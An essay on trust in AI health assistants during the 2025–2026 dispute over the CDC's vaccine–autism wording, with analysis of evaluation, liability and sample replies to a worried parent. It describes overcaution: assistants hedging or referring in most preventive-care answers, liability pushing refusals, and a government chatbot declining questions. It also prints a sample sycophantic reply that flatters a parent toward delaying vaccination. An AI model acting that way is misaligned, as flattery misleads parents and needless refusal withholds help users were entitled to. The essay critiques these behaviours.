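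When AI persuades people openly, a milder concern is that they may rely on it instead of learning to judge evidence themselves. Participants in a study by Rani and colleagues became no better at judging news on their own. Rani and colleagues also note that earlier experiments left it unclear how much people had learned to judge evidence and how much they had relied on the AI.

The strongest answer to the autonomy argument is that a myth also interferes with a person's choices. A parent who wants a healthy child but refuses a vaccine because of a false claim is failing to get what they want, and accurate information gives them back some control. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation generally leaves people to make their own choices, so its wrongness has little to do with autonomy. The appeal to autonomy is also weaker when parents decide for a child, because the child bears most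 of the risk.

That answer justifies correcting the myth, even firmly, but not hiding a side effect or letting a parent think a chatbot is a nurse, because either would replace one false belief with another. An emergency might excuse such methods, but a routine vaccination usually leaves time for an honest conversation.

### Telling users the assistant's aim

A health service could tell parents at the start that its chatbot is there to encourage vaccination. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs nearly as much when people knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. But the experiment was too small to rule out that the warning cut the effect by more than half, or that it slightly strengthened it.

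A health service may not need its chatbot to persuade, since a model told to inform did about as well as one told to persuade. If the chatbot does aim to persuade, a parent at home who reads that it will try to change their mind may close the chat.

A short notice may also leave out what people most need to know. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are the target of manipulation does not neutralise it, because they also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. For a vaccine chatbot, that would mean naming the organisation that wrote its instructions and explaining how it uses personal data.

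Disclosing a chatbot's aim appears to weaken accurate arguments only slightly. It may barely weaken misleading ones either, since people can't check most claims in the middle of a conversation. Parents who know the chatbot's aim can tell which way its answers are likely to lean, but they still need a way to check whether those answers are true.

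## What could justify trust in an AI health assistant

A parent who knows a chatbot's purpose still needs a reason to believe its answers. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. Health agencies often describe their task as rebuilding trust, but O'Neill argues that sensible people want to trust only those who deserve it, not simply to trust more.

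By this standard, doubling the number of people who trust AI with their health would be neither good nor bad in itself. If people trusted a sycophantic assistant as much as a reliable doctor, they would be worse off. People can also limit their trust to particular matters. A parent can sensibly trust an assistant to explain how a vaccine works without trusting it to judge a rash. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she calls intelligent trust a matter of judgement, and people need evidence to make that judgement.

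### What stands behind a doctor

Few patients can assess a doctor's competence or honesty, so they rely on institutions. Medical schools and licensing exams screen for competence. Doctors have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first, and patients harmed by negligence can sue. A regular doctor knows the patient's history and will probably see them again, so the doctor has a chance to learn if earlier advice was wrong. Nurses, pharmacists and specialists see some of the doctor's work and can object to it.

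These safeguards can fail, as the MMR–autism myth shows. It took off in 1998, when Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published a paper on 12 children in *The Lancet*. He had not disclosed that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers had paid him. Ten of his co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2010, the same year the British regulator struck him off the medical register. For years, parents who believed the claim could cite a licensed doctor and a leading journal.

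Less dramatic failures are common. US drug companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database, but disclosure does not remove the payments' influence. Many doctors lack time to discuss misinformation, and some patients never see the same doctor twice. A licence sets only a minimum standard, so it does not guarantee the best available advice. In the study by Wu and colleagues, generalist doctors wrote worse plans for difficult cases than leading AI models did.

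### What stands behind an assistant

A published evaluation is the closest thing an AI assistant has to a licensing exam. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria that 262 doctors helped write. OpenAI has an interest in the result when it marks its own models, but it published the test so that others could run it too.

A single accuracy score can hide whether a worried parent should trust a model's denials. Suppose a test contains 190 myths and ten well-founded concerns. A model that rejects all 200 claims scores 95%, but its denials are no evidence that a claim is false, because it denies true claims too. A better test would use 100 of each and report the results separately. If a model denied 95 of the myths and ten of the well-founded concerns, its denials would deserve as much weight as the reliable doctor's in the earlier example.

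Detecting rare errors requires much larger tests. If an assistant makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (statisticians divide three by the number of answers to get a rough upper limit). At that rate, an assistant that answered a million similar questions a day would make 10,000 dangerous mistakes.

Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good test result may apply to a product that is no longer on sale. Standards for what to test are still in early development. DeVerna and colleagues cite COMPASS-GH, a roadmap for defining standards for AI that answers general health questions.

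Readers can check an individual answer if the assistant cites sources that exist. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. When staff asked ChatGPT for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, it replied that it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted, but it listed no papers. Developers could use software to confirm that each reference exists and supports the sentence beside it, but a parent would still struggle to tell whether the assistant had chosen the references fairly.

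An assistant can state how sure it is. This helps justify trust only if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it calls 90% certain are right about nine times in ten. Researchers can measure this, and developers could publish the results by subject.

### Instructions, advertising and audits

The company or agency that offers a chatbot usually writes instructions for the underlying model, which users don't see. *Training the public health workforce for generative AI* (2026) provides an exception by printing the full instructions for VaxSense, an Italian vaccine chatbot. The developers told it to be empathetic, evidence-based, reassuring and aware of cultural differences. Publishing the instructions makes it possible for a critic to object to "reassuring", since some worries about vaccines are justified.

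Users may also judge an organisation by its chatbot. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 416 Americans who had just used Florence, a chatbot from the World Health Organization (WHO). People who found Florence competent and caring also tended to think the WHO was willing to listen, and people who thought this reported stronger intentions to vaccinate. The survey measured everything in one session, so these results may reflect how people already felt about the WHO.

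Advertising gives developers a conflict of interest. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised they would not influence answers or appear near conversations about health. Outsiders can check where advertisements appear much more easily than whether commercial interests shape an answer. A public register like the one for doctors could show what health companies pay AI developers for advertisements and partnerships. It would not cover the simplest conflict, that a developer profits when users enjoy the answers and come back.

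Independent auditors could test such promises. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that an audit can justify trust only by revealing who is trustworthy and who isn't. An auditor of health assistants would therefore need to use questions the developers had not seen, test the version that the public uses, and publish the failures. Users would then have to trust the auditor, and any other arrangement would also require some trust. A lecture published by the University of Cambridge points out that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete.

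### Who answers for a bad answer

A doctor's negligent advice can lead to a malpractice claim, but the law on AI advice is less settled. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy barred customers from using its products to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. This rule leaves much of the responsibility with the customer.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

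These are allegations, and a suit over a company's advertising differs from an injured patient's malpractice claim. If the states win, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent harmful answers. They may also have a reason to refuse questions their assistants could answer well, because a company is more likely to be sued for giving bad advice than for declining to answer.

Some of a doctor's safeguards have no real counterpart in an AI assistant, which cannot feel a child's abdomen and has no licence to lose. In Consumer Reports, the doctor Kisha Davis warns that a chatbot doesn't know the person using it. Developers can partly fix this by letting users connect their medical records, as OpenAI began to do in January 2026, but an assistant still rarely learns what happened to a patient after they took its advice. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public exchanges with the chatbot Grok on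 social media, found that people were willing to question and debate it but seemed unwilling to endorse it socially. The study suggests that this is partly because Grok has no reputation or identity that people can verify.

One advantage an assistant has over a doctor is that researchers can ask it the same question 10,000 times, changing only the user's politics or income, and compare the answers. If developers allowed this testing, the public could know more about how an assistant behaves than about how almost any clinician does.

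### When official advice and medical opinion diverge

For decades, the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA) gave much the same answers about vaccines, so an assistant could have cited either. In November 2025, the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that the page had previously said studies had shown no link. The new version says that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism" and that health authorities have ignored studies that support a link.

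The CDC's website was inconsistent about vaccines and autism. The page kept its heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* (2025) reports that a note attributed this to an agreement with Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee. Patient Care Online (2025) reports that the old language remained elsewhere on the website, including on a page for parents. In the Annenberg centre's survey that month, half of adults were unsure which position the website took, and only 20% correctly chose the new wording.

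A spokesman for the health department told CBS News that the change reflected "gold standard science" because studies had not definitively ruled out a link. The AMA replied that decades of studies show none, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America called the change "reckless and harmful". The American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 studies covering over 5.6 million people. Fiona Havers, a former CDC official, told ABC News that several experts used to vet changes to the agency's communications, but that its scientists had now been "sidelined completely".

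"Not ruled out" is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because no study can rule out effects of every size. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study of more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. The researchers found no significant difference in autism risk between children who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not, even among children whose siblings had autism. They estimated the risk for vaccinated children at 0.93 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). That interval corresponds to between about 15 fewer and about two more autism cases per 10,000 vaccinated children. The CDC's new summary of the MMR evidence does not cite the study.

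Official advice on childhood vaccines has changed too. KFF's *Trust and Confidence in the CDC Remain at Low Point* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the administration removed the hepatitis B, flu and COVID-19 vaccines from the routine childhood schedule but kept MMR and polio. In August, Trump ordered further changes and publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

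Many paediatricians have stopped sending families to the CDC. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that some paediatricians now write their own guidance. The Massachusetts Governor's Office has told residents to rely on the state's health department instead. Headlines collected by the vaccine information site Viral Truths in October describe a renewed lawsuit by more than a dozen states and an appeal over a court order that blocked Kennedy's appointees to a vaccine advisory panel. An assistant that relies on its training data could easily cite an outdated vaccine schedule.

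### Three rules an assistant could follow

A developer could tell an assistant to follow the official body, follow the professional consensus, or weigh the evidence and report any disagreement. The table applies each rule to two questions, using the schedule from early 2026 for the second.

| Rule | Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | Should every baby have the hepatitis B vaccine? |
|---|---|---|
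| Follow the official body | Studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines | Not as a matter of routine |
| Follow the professional consensus | No | Yes |
| Weigh the evidence and report disagreement | Strong evidence says no, though the CDC now says that studies have not ruled out a link | The government dropped it from the routine schedule; paediatricians still recommend it; these are the reasons each side gives |

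One advantage of having the assistant follow the official body is that anyone can check whether it has done so. Elected governments also have some right to decide what public money pays for. But this rule doesn't settle which body to follow when a state contradicts the CDC, and it makes the assistant only as reliable as whoever controls the official page.

The US government has built an assistant on roughly this rule. America.gov, launched on September 29, 2026, promises answers only from official sources. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that Google's Gemini and the chatbot Grok helped develop it. At first, the rule made it surprisingly independent. When Legum asked about Trump's claim that the country requires "72 jabs" for children, the chatbot answered that the CDC issues guidance rather than requirements, and that combination vaccines reduce the number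 of injections.

This independence was fragile. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that the chatbot began declining questions about the 2020 election while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). If the government published the chatbot's instructions with the date of each change, the public could check. The doctor and journalist Céline Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), and points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Even with fixed instructions, its answers on autism could change whenever an agency rewrote a page.

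Following the professional consensus protects an assistant's advice from a change of government, and more people would accept that advice. In an Annenberg centre survey, 35% of adults said they would be more likely to accept the AMA's advice if the AMA and the CDC disagreed about a vaccine's safety, compared with 16% for the CDC's. Republicans also preferred the AMA, by 31% to 13%, though 32% of them would accept neither. But medical societies can be wrong, and they have their own interests, since their members give vaccines and some societies take money from drug companies. An assistant that only repeated their conclusions would also have little to offer someone who distrusts the societies.

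Weighing the evidence gives such a person reasons they can examine. But it also depends most on the assistant's competence, and a sycophantic model could favor whichever conclusion the user already leaned toward. Reporting a disagreement can also mislead. Czech adults greatly underestimated doctors' support for COVID-19 vaccines, perhaps because journalists gave both sides similar amounts of time. The statement "Authorities disagree about vaccines and autism" would be true but would leave much the same false impression. The assistant has to say who disagrees, about what, and how much evidence each side has.

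For a factual question such as the one about autism, the best of these rules is to weigh the evidence, using the professional consensus to check the assistant's reasoning. If a model's analysis contradicts dozens of studies and every major medical society, the model has most likely made a mistake. When an official body changes its position, a new trial just before the change would be a reason to follow it, but the arrival of a new political appointee would not.

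Answers to questions about the childhood vaccine schedule depend partly on values. Two people who agree on a baby's risk of catching hepatitis B can disagree about whether that risk justifies vaccinating every baby. An assistant should therefore report what the government and the paediatricians each recommend, and why. It should also state the official schedule accurately, even if the evidence favours another, because official recommendations can affect what insurers cover and what schools require.

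### How assistants have handled the dispute

In the October test that Ross describes, ChatGPT cited the CDC for the two-dose measles schedule but said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, a position the CDC no longer holds. Staff also pressed it to help them refuse vaccines. When they asked what to tell a doctor in support of not vaccinating, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help with questions about autism or side effects. This was one informal test of one product, so it can't show how often ChatGPT answers this way.

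*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) provides a larger and more systematic test. It paired models with users who held five different views of vaccine safety, from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting, with 50 conversations for each view. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the consensus that vaccines are safe and effective). When the models had no information about the user, the tested GPT model averaged 9.80 and the Claude model 8.44. The GPT model's answers moved very slightly towards the user's view, and the Claude model's did not move. Neither model refused to answer.

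The steadiness matters more than the difference between 9.80 and 8.44, because an answer that mentioned real side effects might have scored lower than one that left them out, despite being better. These users also stated only their own opinions. A user who quotes the CDC is harder to answer, since earlier research found that models accept false claims more readily when a prompt attributes them to a senior clinician.

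Researchers could test this by asking an assistant the same question with and without the CDC's new wording. They should include cases in which an official body changed its advice for good reasons, because an assistant that ignored every such change would also be unsafe.

### Answering a parent who quotes the CDC

Suppose a parent writes that the CDC now admits vaccines may cause autism, and that their son is due for his MMR vaccine next week.

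Much of the claim's persuasive force comes from the word "admits", because an admission is persuasive when the speaker would rather not make it. Suppose the parent was 5% sure that vaccines cause autism, and thinks the CDC would have made this statement 50% of the time if that were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, their belief should rise to 72%. But the CDC now answers to a health secretary who campaigned against vaccines for years. If the parent thinks its current leaders would make the statement 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, their belief should rise only to about 6%.

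A sycophantic assistant might reply: "You're right to be concerned, and it's great that you're doing your own research. Now that even the CDC admits there may be a link, it makes sense to wait until we know more. You know your son best."

This reply treats "not ruled out" as if it were a finding and recommends a delay without mentioning the risk of measles. Pennsylvania alone had recorded more than 1,000 cases in 2026 by early October.

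An assistant that lectures might reply: "That is false. Scientists have debunked this myth many times. Vaccines are completely safe, and parents who hesitate put other children in danger. You should vaccinate your son on schedule."

The parent can open the CDC's website and see that the first sentence is wrong, or at least that the CDC did change its position. "Completely safe" is also untrue, and the reply contains no evidence.

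A better reply might be: "The CDC did change its page in November 2025. It now says studies haven't ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism, which isn't the same as finding that they do. The main US medical societies disagree with the change. A Danish study that followed more than 650,000 children found no significant difference in autism diagnoses between those who'd had the MMR vaccine and those who hadn't. About 1 in 100 children in the study were diagnosed. MMR does have side effects. Fever is fairly common and occasionally brings on a seizure. Measles is much more dangerous, so I'd recommend having the vaccine on time unless his doctor has told you he has an immune problem or another reason to avoid it. Is autism your main worry, or something else? I can link to the study or help you write questions for his doctor."

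The table gives the main finding behind each feature of this reply.

| Feature | Finding |
|---|---|
| Explains what the CDC changed | Half of adults did not know which position its website took (Annenberg survey) |
| Reports that medical societies disagree | Czech adults who learned that most doctors trusted the vaccines were about 4 points more likely to get one |
| Gives specific evidence | AI conversations without evidence or reasoning lowered conspiracy beliefs by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version |
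| Responds to what the parent wrote | Conversations about the Trump and Kirk shootings worked much better than a fixed list of facts |
| Describes what the study found as well as rejecting the claim | A bare list of vaccine myths labelled "false" did not significantly reduce belief in them |
| Mentions side effects | People sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines found a balanced text more trustworthy than a persuasive one |
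| Asks about other worries | Motivational interviewing includes such questions, but a large trial of it found no overall benefit |
| Offers help with questions for the doctor | Chinese parents with a chatbot consulted health professionals more often and booked more vaccinations |

Randomised comparisons support including facts, whereas the case for asking about other worries rests mostly on the practical point that an assistant can't answer a concern it hasn't heard. Several of the findings concern other vaccines or conspiracy theories. Nobody has tested this reply as a whole, and its features might not work as well together as they do separately. The reply is also rather long, and a parent who wanted a quick answer could stop after the Danish study, which is a reason to put the evidence before the questions.

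The parent has mentioned an appointment next week, and an assistant that described the evidence without drawing a conclusion would leave them to do the hardest part alone. Some people might consider the recommendation in the reply too pushy, but the assistant gives its reasons, and the parent can reject them.

### When to send someone to a clinician

Many assistants have recommended further advice almost automatically. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* compared AI answers with the advice of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that reviews screening and other preventive care. In the first round of tests, 98% of the answers hedged or encouraged the user to seek more information or a consultation, often when the panel's recommendation was clear. In a later round, 85% did. AI models sorted the answers and put hedging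 and referral in one category, so the share that sent people to a doctor is unknown.

If an assistant ends every answer with "ask your doctor", that advice cannot help a parent decide whether to call tonight. Suppose 5% of parents who ask about a fever after a vaccination have a child who needs to see a doctor that day. If the assistant refers all of them, a referred child still has a 5% chance of needing urgent care. If it refers 90% of the urgent cases and 10% of the others, a referred child has a 32% chance, and a child who is not referred has less than a 1% chance. But it also misses one urgent case in ten. For a dangerous illness, that is too many, and a developer should accept more false alarms to catch nearly every urgent case.

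Referral is therefore a design choice, and the right threshold depends on the question. An assistant should send people to a clinician when symptoms could be urgent, when the answer depends on an examination or their medical history, or when they need a prescription or an injection. It should explain why they need to go and how soon. Whether MMR causes autism meets none of these conditions, so the assistant should answer that question first and then offer help with the appointment. But a parent whose child has a weakened immune system needs a doctor's advice before the vaccine.

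An assistant can also do harm by referring too few people to care. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* cites a West Health-Gallup estimate that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a provider because of a chatbot's advice. Some of them will have had only a cold and avoided an unnecessary visit, but the estimate does not separate them from people who needed care.

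### People without a doctor they trust

Telling people to ask their doctor does not help those who have none. An assistant can instead suggest a pharmacist, a local health department or a community health centre that bases its fees on income, and can explain which programmes pay for children's vaccines. It can also help a parent describe symptoms clearly, so that a short visit covers more. KTVU's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* cites a WHO estimate that more than half of the world's population lacks proper access to health care. It quotes a researcher who thinks AI could be an important resource for people without such access, but does not think that people who have a doctor should give one up for AI.

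For people without access to a good doctor, an AI health assistant should be compared with what they would otherwise use, such as a search engine, a relative or nothing, rather than with an ideal doctor. An assistant could be worth using on that basis and still be too unreliable to replace a good doctor. Its developer should not lower the standard for this reason, because people without a doctor are also the least likely to have anyone who will notice a mistake.

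In a speech that Gounder quotes, Kennedy called AI a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and said it could free people from "medical tyranny". An assistant could easily win the trust of someone who distrusts doctors by agreeing that doctors hide the truth, but that would give the user a reason to stay away from the only people who can examine them.

It is more honest for the assistant to ask the person what happened. A doctor may have dismissed their symptoms, in which case another clinician could help. If they suspect that doctors take money from drug companies, the assistant can show them how to look up payments to their own doctor. It can also ask what evidence they would accept, and point to studies from other countries by researchers who do not answer to American officials or companies.

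None of this requires the person to vaccinate first. When the University of Pennsylvania staff asked ChatGPT for a nearby doctor who would let them refuse vaccines, it found a paediatric practice that welcomes unvaccinated children and explained that such a policy does not mean the doctors will sign exemptions. A child registered there has a doctor who can treat an ear infection, get to know the family and bring up measles again at the next visit, even if the referral could look like giving in.
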